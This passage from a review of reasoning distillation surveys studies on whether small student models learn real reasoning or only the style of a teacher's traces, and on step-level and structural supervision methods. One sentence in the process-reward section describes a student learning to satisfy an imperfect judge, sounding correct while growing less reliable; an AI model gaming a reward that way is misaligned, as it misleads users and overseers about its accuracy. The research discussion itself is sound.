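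Next, Lippmann and Yang gave GPT-4o, which has no special training in long reasoning, a prompt with descriptions of the stages and pivots and instructions to backtrack as much as possible. GPT-4o had up to five attempts at each problem, and they kept only traces with the correct answer. This produced 18,242 styled traces averaging 2,101 tokens, which they compared with an equal number from DeepSeek-R1 averaging 2,521. They also made two control sets. In one, a smaller model replaced the final answer of each styled trace with a plausible wrong one. The other contained only questions and answers.

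All three students were already instruction-tuned. Each cell gives the scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond:

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 / 6.7 / 26.3 | 52.8 / 10.0 / 28.8 | 76.8 / 16.7 / 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces | 68.4 / 23.3 / 31.3 | 78.2 / 33.3 / 38.9 | 89.0 / 53.3 / 56.1 |
| Styled GPT-4o traces | 64.2 / 16.7 / 29.3 | 77.0 / 33.3 / 34.8 | 83.4 / 46.7 / 53.0 |
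| Styled, wrong final answers | 48.2 / 10.0 / 28.4 | 62.8 / 20.0 / 29.9 | 80.2 / 26.7 / 51.3 |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6 / 6.7 / 26.9 | 56.2 / 13.3 / 30.0 | 78.8 / 20.0 / 49.8 |

On MATH-500, the styled traces produced 87%, 95% and 54% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1's traces did. On AIME, the Ministral student solved 33.3% of the problems and the Qwen student 46.7%, while their teacher, GPT-4o, solved 13.3%, or 16.7% with the special prompt. Selecting correct traces may explain part of this gap, but the students can't have outscored their teacher by so much simply by learning its mathematics.

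The experiment lacks one important control, a student trained on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions to the same problems. Without it, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the style and how much from 18,242 correct worked solutions. The prompt also probably added more than style. Its instructions were to test intermediate results and correct any inconsistencies, so a typical trace presumably contains real checks like the 30 + 6 = 36 in the pens example. Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone improves reasoning, since the body of each trace is still correct.

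The wrong answers did more damage here than in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Lippmann and Yang's students kept between 41% and 52% of the improvement from the styled traces on MATH-500, while Yu and colleagues' students kept about 95% of theirs. The likely reason is that Yu and colleagues' teacher made a mistake and then followed it to a wrong answer, whereas here the answer contradicts the trace, as if the pens trace reached 6 pens each and then gave 7 as the final answer. A student trained on such examples learns to ignore its own working at the last step. The same problem may explain why mismatched solutions did so badly in Yang and colleagues' study.

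### Trace length and human effort

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) believe that a student model copies its teacher's long-windedness without learning when a long trace is worth writing. The first idiom in their title, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, describes someone who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets how to walk normally.

They started from an earlier finding that reasoning models write longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve. They gave 14 models problems in arithmetic, formal logic, relational reasoning and everyday causal judgment, for which earlier researchers had already timed human volunteers. The models were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six students from the DeepSeek-R1 release, and six instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. For each model, they computed the correlation r between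 the logarithm of trace length and the logarithm of human reaction time:

| Models | Mean r with human times | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9 |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 85.7 |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0 |

The students are more accurate than the instruction-tuned models, but the length of their traces follows difficulty for humans less closely. Their trace lengths don't follow the teacher's more closely either. Within each task, they correlated with DeepSeek-R1's at 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the instruction-tuned models, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Hu and colleagues also report a "Linear Inflation Law", in which distillation makes a model's output about 2.44 times as long regardless of how hard the problem is.

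That law can't explain the fall in correlation. If a student wrote 2.44 times as much as its baseline on every problem, the logarithm of each length would rise by log 2.44. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation, so the students' correlation would still have been 0.53. The 2.44 comes from a regression on each model's average length divided by its accuracy, and averages don't show how a student divides its effort among problems.

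Hu and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as the students' own versions before distillation, and take the fall from 0.53 to 0.34 to mean that distillation overwrote the students' existing alignment. But Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that at least the two smallest students came from the Qwen2.5-Math base models. Those students never had the extra training that produced the instruction-tuned versions, so they didn't have that alignment to lose. A fair test would measure the base models themselves.

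Hu and colleagues also attribute the teacher's higher correlation to reinforcement learning, but they didn't include any small model trained that way. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and the largest student has 70 billion, so size could account for some of the gap. As a remedy, they suggest training only on traces with verified answers, but DeepSeek-AI had already filtered the reasoning traces used to train these students by correctness.

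Even with better controls, trace length would be limited evidence. It can show that the problems on which a student writes most differ from those on which its teacher writes most or people take longest. But reaction times measure what people find hard, and a small model may struggle with other things. Token counts also don't distinguish a useful check from repetition. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether length reflects real computation, even in models trained by reinforcement learning.

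### Skill that was already there

A simpler explanation for the large gain from ten solutions is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve most of the problems and the usual prompt lowered its score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the same model, before any fine-tuning, on MATH-500 with several prompts. It scored 0.0 with DeepSeek's template, 50.6 with Qwen's own, 61.6 with four worked examples and 69.0 with the question alone. Yang and colleagues' baseline of 54.2 is close to the score with Qwen's template. Removing the template might have produced about 15 of their 27 points of gain without training, though the two groups' test settings may differ. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pre-training data, in which case the "base" model would already have been trained to answer questions.

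An even smaller cue can have a larger effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of each response from Olmo-3-7B, an open base model. The tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Responses also grew longer, but the cue still helped when the researchers cut all responses to the same length. Other openings produced responses twice as long and did worse than no cue.

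Wang and colleagues then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for the later part of pre-training and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. Starting a response with "Chicken" now gave 37.2%, compared with 2.4% after the same training on unedited data. The opening word therefore works because the model has seen it in front of reasoning, not because of anything in the word itself. In the original data, "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces.

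A few tokens can unlock a model's reasoning skill, so a small amount of distillation may do no more than that. This gives only limited support to the view that copying transfers little beyond format, because Olmo-3-7B had already trained on many reasoning traces by predicting the next token, which is the same objective as imitation. Some of the skill that a cue brings out may therefore have come from earlier copying, although Wang and colleagues found that the cue "Okay" helped somewhat even before that training.

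Copying format can also be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) first trained the small base model OLMo-2-1B to imitate eight three-line traces with nonsensical sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. These traces resemble the pens trace that keeps only the format. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, the model solved 69.3% of the test set within two attempts, compared with 60.7% after first imitating thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% without any imitation. Starting with eight traces with correct sums led to only 60.9%, so luck may explain some of the advantage of the nonsensical ones.

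Without reinforcement learning, the content of the solutions mattered a great deal. When Misra and colleagues raised the share of corrupted solutions from zero to 100%, average accuracy after imitation fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Each corrupted set repeated a single kind of error, such as multiplying instead of dividing, which a student could learn as a rule. That may be why these errors did so much more harm than a real teacher's varied mistakes.

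If distillation only cued existing skill, a student would more reliably solve problems it could already solve, but wouldn't solve new ones. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving models 256 attempts at each problem. A model that fails all 256 very probably has a success rate below about 1.2%, since the chance of that many failures at that rate is about 5% (0.988²⁵⁶). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on traces from QwQ-32B, using only problems that the student had already solved at least once. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the untrained model shrank with more attempts, and the untrained model eventually overtook it. The trained student failed every attempt at seven of 18 hard problems that the untrained model had solved between one and four times.

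By contrast, DeepSeek-AI's student of the same size solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts. The untrained model solved 56.7%, and doubling its attempts to 512 didn't raise that figure. The difference is only four problems out of 30, but MATH-500 showed the same pattern. A cue alone can't easily explain this, so large-scale distillation seems to add something new.

It is less clear what distillation adds. DeepSeek-AI's 7-billion-parameter student can solve a wider range of problems after distillation. Kim and colleagues attribute this to new knowledge, because their own student learned its teacher's reasoning patterns and showed no such gain. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) attributes it to new reasoning patterns. Neither comparison settles the question, because Kim and colleagues' student trained on at most 30,000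 traces and DeepSeek-AI's on about 800,000, and the two also had different teachers and problems.

### One observation that would separate the readings

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Lippmann and Yang define style mainly by "structural attributes", including how often a trace backtracks, which Li and colleagues count as structure. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, found that a student trained on fewer than 920 examples used many more logical connectors and humanlike expressions. They took this as a sign of flexible reasoning, but it could equally be mimicry. Counting these words can't show which it is, since Li and colleagues' students wrote plenty of stock words after training on shuffled traces and gained nothing.

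Planting an error would be more informative, because the student's response would show whether it has learned to check its work or has only copied the format. Suppose an experimenter starts the pens solution for the student: "Three boxes of 12 make 36 pens. Giving 6 away leaves 32. Wait, let me check:". A student that has copied only the format will write something like "yes, good" and divide 32 by 5. A student that has learned what the check is for will add 32 and 6, get 38 instead of 36, and redo the subtraction.

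The experimenter should then give the same opening to the model as it was before distillation, sampling many times and repeating the test on many problems. If that model corrects the error about as often as the student does, distillation has added little beyond the habit of writing "Wait, let me check". If it almost never does, even in hundreds of attempts, the student has learned from the traces how to check.

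## The view that individual steps need their own supervision

A student model that writes "let me check" without checking has learned the words that recur in every trace but not the calculation, which changes from one problem to the next. Some researchers attribute this to the imitation loss, which weights all tokens equally even though most are routine and only a few determine the answer. They propose step-level supervision, a training signal that labels, weights or scores individual steps.

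Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization*. A question lists two magenta and three silver chargers on a floor and asks how many chargers remain after someone removes everything magenta. The student's explanation matched its teacher's almost word for word until it stated that two silver chargers were left.

### Weighting the tokens that matter

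The simplest form of step-level supervision adds a weight w_i to each term of the imitation loss:

$$L_w(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Ordinary imitation sets every w_i to 1. If each word, number and symbol counts as one token, the original pens trace has 30 tokens. Three of them state a newly calculated result (36, 30 and 6), so together they have a tenth of the total weight. Raising their weights to 10 and leaving the rest at 1 would increase their share to 30/57, or 53%.

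Results that carry a tenth of the weight can still supply more than a tenth of the training signal, because the standard loss penalizes unlikely tokens most. Suppose the student gives each of the 27 routine tokens a probability of 0.95 and each of the three results a probability of 0.5. The routine tokens then add about 1.4 to the loss and the results about 2.1, so the results supply 60% of it without any extra weight. The case for weighting is stronger when the teacher's wording is hard to predict, because the student then keeps receiving large corrections for its wording.

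### Two early ways of dividing the task

The idea of supervising parts of a solution separately is as old as chain-of-thought distillation. In Socratic CoT, the method from *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models* (Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan, 2022), one small model learns the teacher's way of structuring a problem as sub-questions, and another learns to answer them in turn. For the pens problem, the sub-questions might be how many pens there are, how many remain after the gift and how many each person gets.

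The pair of GPT-2 students, each with 774 million parameters, solved 17.89% of GSM8K, compared with 14.10% for a single student trained on the human-written solutions. Supplying GPT-3's sub-questions at test time raised the pair's score to 21.08%. But a single student that learned to write both the sub-questions and the answers reached only 13.25%. So adding sub-questions to the trace was not enough, and the gain came with a second model, which doubled the number of parameters. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the pair scored 18.14%, below the 23.60% of a student trained on ordinary chains of thought. Small models also had difficulty asking good sub-questions. GPT-2 produced the right number of them for only 42% of problems, or 80% when it also had the equations of the solution.

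Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, separated the answer from the reasoning instead. Their student learns two tasks, and a tag in front of the question tells it which to perform:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

The rationale is the teacher's written reasoning, and λ sets its weight in training. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, a 220-million-parameter student trained this way scored 49.58%, compared with 43.50% when it learned to write the rationale and then the answer as one text, and 43.58% when it trained on answers alone. A 770-million-parameter student outperformed the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on this test after training on 80% of the data.

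Despite its name, this method weights the rationale as a whole rather than step by step. The student also answers without writing out its reasoning, which is a disadvantage when it has to work the answer out. In *Skip-Thinking*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a small GPT-2 student on joining the last letters of several words. The student scored 4.00% with Hsieh and colleagues' method and 21.33% with ordinary imitation.

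### Training on one chunk at a time

Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of imitation to the averaging of gradients. Each update averages the gradient over all the tokens in a batch, so the many connecting words can outweigh the few calculations. In a sample of 50 traces for addition and subtraction problems, the "core reasoning tokens" made up 8.9% of the text.

Chunk-wise training cuts each trace into a fixed number of chunks and makes a separate training example of each. The student receives the problem and the earlier chunks, but the loss covers only the next chunk. Before each pass over the data, a search moves the chunk boundaries to lower the student's loss. A further stage, skip-thinking, deletes one chunk at a time. If the student still reaches the right answer, it learns to leave that chunk out.

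The smallest GPT-2 student improved from 56.88% to 100% at tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. On MultiArith, chunking raised the same student's score from 14.44% to 17.77%, and skipping raised it further to 22.77%. The gain was much smaller for a stronger student, Llama-3.2-3B, which rose from 79.15% to 80.21% on GSM8K, a difference that could be chance. Training also took about twice as long as ordinary imitation.

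Chen and colleagues' own control experiments cast doubt on the explanation. They tried the simplest form of weighted loss, doubling the weight on the tokens that state the result of each swap. This had no visible effect on accuracy, which went from 37.33% to 36.88% for one GPT-2 student and from 41.77% to 42.22% for a larger one. Doubling is a mild change, though, since it would raise a 9% share of the weight to only about 16%.

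Chunking doesn't remove the routine text either, because summaries and transitions still get their own training examples. It replaces one large update with several small ones. Chen and colleagues found that simply reducing the batch size also raised accuracy, so the smaller updates may explain much of the benefit.

Dividing traces into single steps lowered accuracy on the swapping task from 37.33% to 14.22%, or to 30.22% when a label marked the stage the student had reached. The students often repeated steps until they ran out of space. The number of steps varies from problem to problem, and a student that trains on each step separately has trouble learning when to stop. In this case, step-level supervision damaged the structure of the reasoning, meaning which steps occur in it.

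### Finding key steps by comparing traces

To use a weighted loss, researchers must first identify the steps that deserve more weight. Dai and colleagues' method, EDIT, looks for them in pairs of similar traces that reach different answers. The teacher, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, first solved problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, and the researchers kept both its right and its wrong traces. For the problems it had missed, they gave it the correct answers and had it write corrected traces. Getting wrong versions of right traces was harder because the teacher rarely followed a false hint, so they showed it examples of matched right and wrong traces and asked for a wrong counterpart. This produced 5,207 pairs.

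The student, LLaMA2-7B, first imitates all the correct traces, including the corrected ones. For the second stage, an algorithm finds the minimum edit distance between the two traces in each pair, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Only the tokens involved in these edits enter the loss:

$$L_{\text{key}} = -\alpha \sum_{i \in K^+} \log p_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x, y_{<i}^+) + \beta \sum_{i \in K^-} \log p_\theta(y_i^- \mid x, y_{<i}^-)$$

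K⁺ and K⁻ are the positions of the differing tokens in the right trace y⁺ and the wrong trace y⁻. Minimizing this loss makes the differing tokens in y⁺ more likely and those in y⁻ less likely. Dai and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.025, so the penalty on wrong tokens is comparatively weak.

They tested the student on held-out problems from the same 27 tasks and on four collections outside them: other BIG-Bench tasks, AGIEval (questions from exams written for people) and two sets of school science questions.

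| Training | BIG-Bench Hard | Other BIG-Bench | AGIEval | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 54.2 | 28.7 | 21.6 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Corrected traces added | 59.7 | 30.0 | 24.5 | 61.9 | 45.5 |
| Key-step loss added | 55.4 | 30.1 | 24.2 | 63.6 | 48.3 |
| Both (EDIT) | 60.9 | 31.1 | 25.9 | 64.1 | 50.5 |

On the familiar tasks, the corrected traces alone account for 5.5 points of EDIT's 6.7-point gain. The key-step loss matters more on unfamiliar tasks, where the corrected traces raise the average from 38.8 to 40.5 and adding the loss raises it to 42.9. For three other student models, adding this loss to the corrected traces improved the average on unfamiliar tasks by 0.7 to 3.4 points.

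The gain depends heavily on the settings. Averaged over all five tests, the student scored 44.3 without the key-step loss and 46.5 with it. It scored 45.0 with only the term for right traces, which corresponds to a weighted imitation loss, and 44.3 with only the penalty on wrong traces. When Dai and colleagues kept both terms but doubled β to 0.05, the score fell to 44.4.

The estimate that key steps make up about 4.7% of a trace is the average edit distance as a share of trace length. The prompts asked the teacher for pairs with similar reasoning, so the figure reflects how little the teacher changed and doesn't independently measure how much of a trace decides the answer.

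Edit distance can miss which difference between two solutions led to the others. In the pens example, comparing the original trace with the wrong-number version marks six numbers in the original, although the solutions first differ at 36 and the other five differences follow from it. The algorithm would also mark any change of wording. Dai and colleagues count "however", "despite" and "even though" among the key steps because such words influence the conclusion. These words may mark a real turn in the argument, but a student could also learn them as stock words.

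Dai and colleagues offer two comparisons as evidence that neither the extra data nor ordinary imitation explains their results. First, they trained other students by imitation on equal amounts of data, either repeating the correct traces or including the wrong ones with a label. These students averaged 42.8 and 43.8, below EDIT's 46.5. They also tried direct preference optimization, which compares the probabilities of a whole preferred text and a whole rejected one. The average fell to 8.1, and the student wrote bare answers followed by endless repetition. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the identical tokens that make up most of both texts.

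This suggests that training on nearly identical pairs works better when the loss covers only the differences, but it doesn't show that those differences are the decisive steps. Giving the same weights to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens would help test that, but they don't report such a control.

### Scoring steps with a reward model

A process reward model is a network that evaluates steps directly, without a matched wrong trace. Given a problem and the solution so far, it estimates whether the latest step is correct or useful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this estimate as q(z_t is correct | x, z_1, …, z_t), where x is the problem and z_t is step t, and uses its logarithm as a reward.

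People can label the steps by hand to train such a model, but this is slow and expensive. They must also decide what counts as a correct step. In the pens trace that begins with 38, for example, the step "Giving 6 away leaves 32" follows from the line before, but its result is wrong.

The cheaper way is to stop a solution after each step, let a model finish it several times and count how often it reaches the known answer. Yang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, define the reward for step m as the change in this success rate:

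$$r_m = \hat S_m - \hat S_{m-1}$$

These labels are noisy. With eight continuations, a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 0.25. To reduce the noise, the researchers merge neighboring steps whose rewards have the same sign. The intermediate estimates then cancel, leaving only the errors in the first and last estimates.

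They use the rewards to correct on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores each token. That method penalizes all departures from the teacher, including useful ones. In their example, the student solved a geometry problem, then wrote a passage questioning whether it had read the problem correctly. That passage was closer to the teacher's predictions than the one that reached the answer. Their method ranks the passages of an attempt by progress and by distance from the teacher, and switches off the teacher's signal where the two rankings conflict most. They report consistent improvements over plain on-policy distillation. The example is weak, though, because the questioning passage lowered the success rate by only 0.125, or one continuation in eight.

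*Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) uses a process reward model to weight the loss. At each point in a text, the teacher and the student both propose a next token, and the reward model scores the two proposals. The weight is the student's score divided by the teacher's, so scores of 0.4 for the student and 0.8 for the teacher give a weight of 0.5. A student with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat its 7-billion-parameter teacher at 28.8% of these points, so the teacher's proposal is not better at every step.

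This scheme almost reverses the original argument for step-level supervision. It gives the least weight to the steps where the student is furthest behind, on the grounds that they may be too hard to learn. On seven mathematics tests, the student averaged 59.96 with this scheme, 57.87 with equal weights and 56.20 with the ratio inverted. But 1.8 of the 2.1 points gained over equal weights come from AMC 2023, where the student solved five more of the 40 problems. On four coding tests, the student scored 67.72 with this scheme and 64.67 with equal weights. The inverted ratio also beat equal weights, at 65.33. Before distillation, the student had scored 66.97.

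A related method for models that use external tools, *SOD* (2026), doesn't need a reward model. It treats each response between two tool results as a step and reduces the weight of the teacher's signal when the student's predictions have drifted far from the teacher's. The reasoning is that a failed tool call can lead the student into situations where that signal is unreliable.

### Repairing a trace where the teacher goes wrong

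HEAL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, intervenes at individual steps while the teacher writes the training data and leaves the imitation loss unchanged. It is meant for problems the teacher almost always fails. HEAL takes a failed trace and computes the entropy of the teacher's predictions at each step, which measures how uncertain the teacher is about the next token. It then finds the largest rise in entropy from one step to the next in the first third of the trace, where a mistake in setting up the problem would spoil everything after it. The teacher restarts from just before that point, with the answer as a hint.

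The filter for traces that skip to the known answer uses a ratio for each step:

$$R_t = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(s_t)}{\mathrm{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\le t}) + 0.01}$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is high when the teacher gives the step a low probability. The denominator is the negative log-likelihood of the answer a after that step, given the question q, and is close to 0.01 when the answer is almost certain. A high ratio therefore means an unlikely step has suddenly made the answer almost certain. Zhang and colleagues discard the 20% of traces with the highest peak ratios.

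A real insight can have the same effect. GPT-5.4 rated 13 of 30 discarded traces acceptable. The filter still improved the data. In samples of 30 traces from the repaired set, the number of acceptable traces rose from 22 to 27.

The student trains first on the teacher's unaided solutions, then adds solutions written with access to the answer, and finally adds repaired traces. Trained this way on 919 past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 54.0 on AIME 2024 and averaged 58.9 over five tests. Rejection sampling with the same number of teacher attempts gave 34.2 and 51.1.

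Zhang and colleagues also tested how much it matters where the repair starts:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| No local repair | 42.3 | 54.4 |
| Repair from a random step | 50.2 | 56.1 |
| Repair from the entropy rise | 54.0 | 58.9 |

On AIME 2024, repair from a random step gave about two-thirds of the full benefit, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having more solutions to very hard problems. But across all five tests, choosing the step by entropy accounts for 2.8 points of the 4.5-point benefit. This is better evidence for the value of locating a step than EDIT provides, because it includes a random control.

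### Correct steps that contribute nothing

Even an accurate label may measure the wrong thing. If the pens trace included the sentence "12 is an even number", a model that scores correctness should score it highly, even though it doesn't help solve the problem. The change in success rate is a better measure in this case, because the sentence doesn't change the chance of a right answer. But the same measure gives the check 30 + 6 = 36 a score of almost zero when the subtraction was already right. Checking is useful because the subtraction will sometimes be wrong, and a label based on one successful trace can't reflect that.

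A student can also learn to satisfy an imperfect judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a process reward model favors steps that look plausible, training may produce a model that sounds correct while becoming less reliable. Step-level supervision would then cause the problem it was meant to fix. Even with perfect labels, training on valid steps would not necessarily lead a student to right answers.

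Supervising individual steps also takes a lot of computation. Generating eight continuations after each of 50 steps means 400 for a single trace, or 6.8 million for 17,000 traces. Yang, Wan and colleagues avoid some of this computation by scoring only attempts in which the correct answer appears somewhere. Zhang and colleagues reply that their calculations take place before training and don't slow down the finished student.

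Saadi and Wang accept that good process reward models are scarce outside a few subjects, and offer a version that uses the teacher's own probabilities instead. They report that it still outperforms strong baselines, but it again judges each step by how closely it matches the teacher. A more recent approach, which rewards matching the teacher's whole sequence of sub-problems, also treats the teacher's choices as the standard.

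## Building structure into the training data and the loss

A label on a single step captures little of how the steps of a solution fit together, so several methods try to make the organization of the whole trace explicit. They add structure to the loss, change how the teacher writes, or edit the teacher's finished traces. In all of them, the student still learns mainly by predicting examples. RLKD instead uses reinforcement learning to reward the student for choosing the teacher's sub-problems.

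### Adding structure to the loss

In *Reasoning Scaffolding*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define structure as the sequence of step types in a trace. They collected long traces from DeepSeek-R1, split them at blank lines and gave each step one of seven "signals": contrast, addition, example, opinion or recall, analysis, conclusion, or the start of the final response. Most labels come from a keyword list, in which "but" marks contrast, "also" marks addition and "therefore" marks a conclusion. About 74% of steps open with a listed word. GPT-4.1 agreed with about 87% of the resulting labels, corrected the others and labeled the remaining steps.

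For each step t, the student learns to predict the signal s_t and to write the step given that signal:

$$L_t = -\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\log p_\theta(y_{t,i}\mid x, y_{<t}, y_{t,<i}, s_t)\;-\;\log p_\theta(s_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_{t,i} is token i of the step, N_t is the number of tokens, and y_{<t} is all the earlier steps. Because the first term is an average, the single signal has as much weight as all the text of the step. At test time, a second model predicts the signals. When its confidence falls below 0.96, the student stops reasoning and writes its answer.

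The table gives average scores over two mathematics tests and three sets of commonsense or factual questions, for Qwen2.5 students of three sizes:

| Student | Untrained | Ordinary imitation | Random signals | Predicted signals | Reference signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.0 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| 7B | 76.6 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| 14B | 79.5 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.0 | 90.6 |

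Wen and colleagues' headline results, in the last column, come from giving the student the correct signals for each test problem. These signals would be unavailable for a new problem, and they may reveal when to doubt an answer or settle on one. Using predicted signals gives a fairer comparison and still improves on imitation by 3.3 to 8.0 points. Little of that gain comes from harder mathematics, with an improvement of only 0.4 to 1.7 points on MATH-500.

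Wen and colleagues also argue that dividing the text into steps helps even when the signals are random, but students given random signals do about as well as students trained by ordinary imitation. The random signals are also a weak control, because the researchers gave them to a student trained on meaningful ones. A student that has learned to follow its signals should do worse when they are wrong, whether or not learning them improved its reasoning. Training another student on scrambled labels would be a better test.

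The signals are also close to format, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they are discourse markers rather than logical operations. In the pens example, "okay", "wait" and "so" appear in the same order in the original trace and in the version that keeps only the format, so the keyword list alone can't distinguish the two.

Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UniCoTT*, use links between explanations as the structure, but they impose these links instead of extracting them from the teacher's reasoning. For each question, they lay out a chain, a three-layer binary tree or a randomly connected graph in advance. GPT-3.5 then writes an explanation for each point, given the question, the correct answer and the explanations that lead there. Most of the students are small encoders such as RoBERTa, which classify text but don't generate it. They read the explanations, at test time as well as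 in training, and choose an answer. The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{contrast}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{structure}}$$

The contrast term pulls together the student's internal vectors for explanations that support the same answer and pushes the others apart. For the structure term, a matrix R records the links between explanations. Its entry r_ij is a_ij/d_i, where a_ij is 1 if explanation i leads to explanation j, and d_i is the distance from i to the nearest end point. Multiplying the vectors by R blends each explanation with its neighbors and gives more weight to links near an end point. The loss then pushes the dimensions of the blended vectors to vary and to be uncorrelated with each other.

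On CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims, RoBERTa scored 86.5 with ordinary chains of thought. With UniCoTT, it scored 93.4 using chains, 94.8 using trees and 96.8 using graphs. Removing the part of the structure term that makes the dimensions vary reduced the graph score to 93.2. This ablation doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because that part would spread out any set of vectors. Running the method with a scrambled R would show whether the links matter.

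Graphs beat chains on five of the six question-answering tests, even though the graph's links are random and so can't match how the facts in a question depend on each other. This is some reason to doubt that the gains come from matching that structure. Branches may instead help by producing more varied explanations than a chain, in which each explanation continues the last.

The explanations may also reveal the answer. Zhuang and colleagues mask the answer options in them, but the remaining text was still written to support the correct answer. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 answers 45% correctly by itself. RoBERTa scores 84% without explanations and about 94% with them. The one student that generates text, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, improved from 76.9 to 79.2 on GSM8K, but the method was not compared with ordinary imitation in that experiment.

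### Changing how the teacher writes

When structure means the choice among sub-problems, a teacher can make it easier to learn by choosing consistently. *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents D-RPC, a method that encourages this consistency with a bank of "paths", or short lists of general step names. The teacher, GPT-5.1, labels every training question by type and writes paths for 5% of the questions. A clustering algorithm merges similar types. For each training question, the teacher then receives the closest paths, follows or adapts one, and writes a detailed solution. New paths that lead to correct answers are later added to the bank.

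The pens problem might have the type "share what remains" and the path FindTotal, SubtractPart, DivideEqually. The teacher would fill in these steps as 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30 and 30 ÷ 5 = 6. Suppose another problem has a baker who makes four trays of 9 muffins, burns 8 and shares the rest among 7 people. Without the bank, the teacher might divide first (36/7 − 8/7 = 4), and the student's training data would contain two methods for the same type of problem. With the bank, both solutions would follow the same path. The student learns by ordinary imitation to write the path, the detailed solution and the answer, in that order.

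Yang, Wang and colleagues justify the bank with the chain rule for entropy, which here measures how unpredictable the teacher's text is:

$$H(\text{path}, \text{solution}, \text{answer} \mid x) = H(\text{path} \mid x) + H(\text{solution} \mid x, \text{path}) + H(\text{answer} \mid x, \text{path}, \text{solution})$$

Here x denotes the problem. A bank of K paths limits the first term to log K. A smaller bank therefore leaves the student less to learn, but if it is too small, some problems have no suitable path. In practice, the size hardly mattered, as accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 82.9 and 84.3 with banks of 49 to 145 paths.

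Compared with ordinary chains of thought, D-RPC raised the average score across five tests from 70.2 to 73.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and from 67.6 to 73.2 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

*Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which it calls "formalistic long-time thinking". Small students trained on long traces often kept writing "wait" and "alternatively", or repeated a phrase until they reached the length limit, and never gave an answer. The researchers built traces from scratch, using general-purpose models instead of a reasoning model. Each step has one of seven types, such as splitting up the task, stating a hypothesis, reflecting or answering, and templates determine which types can follow which. Qwen2.5-72B writes the ordinary reasoning and Llama-3.1-70B writes the reflections, so that no model has to find its own mistakes.

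The steps form a tree, and a search algorithm decides which branch j to extend by comparing scores:

$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{v_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n_j}}$$

The first term is the branch's total reward v_j divided by its number of visits n_j. The second term is larger for branches that the search has rarely tried, and C sets its weight. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has 20 visits. A branch with 6 successes in 10 visits scores 1.15 and one with 1 success in 2 visits scores 1.72, so the search extends the less explored branch.

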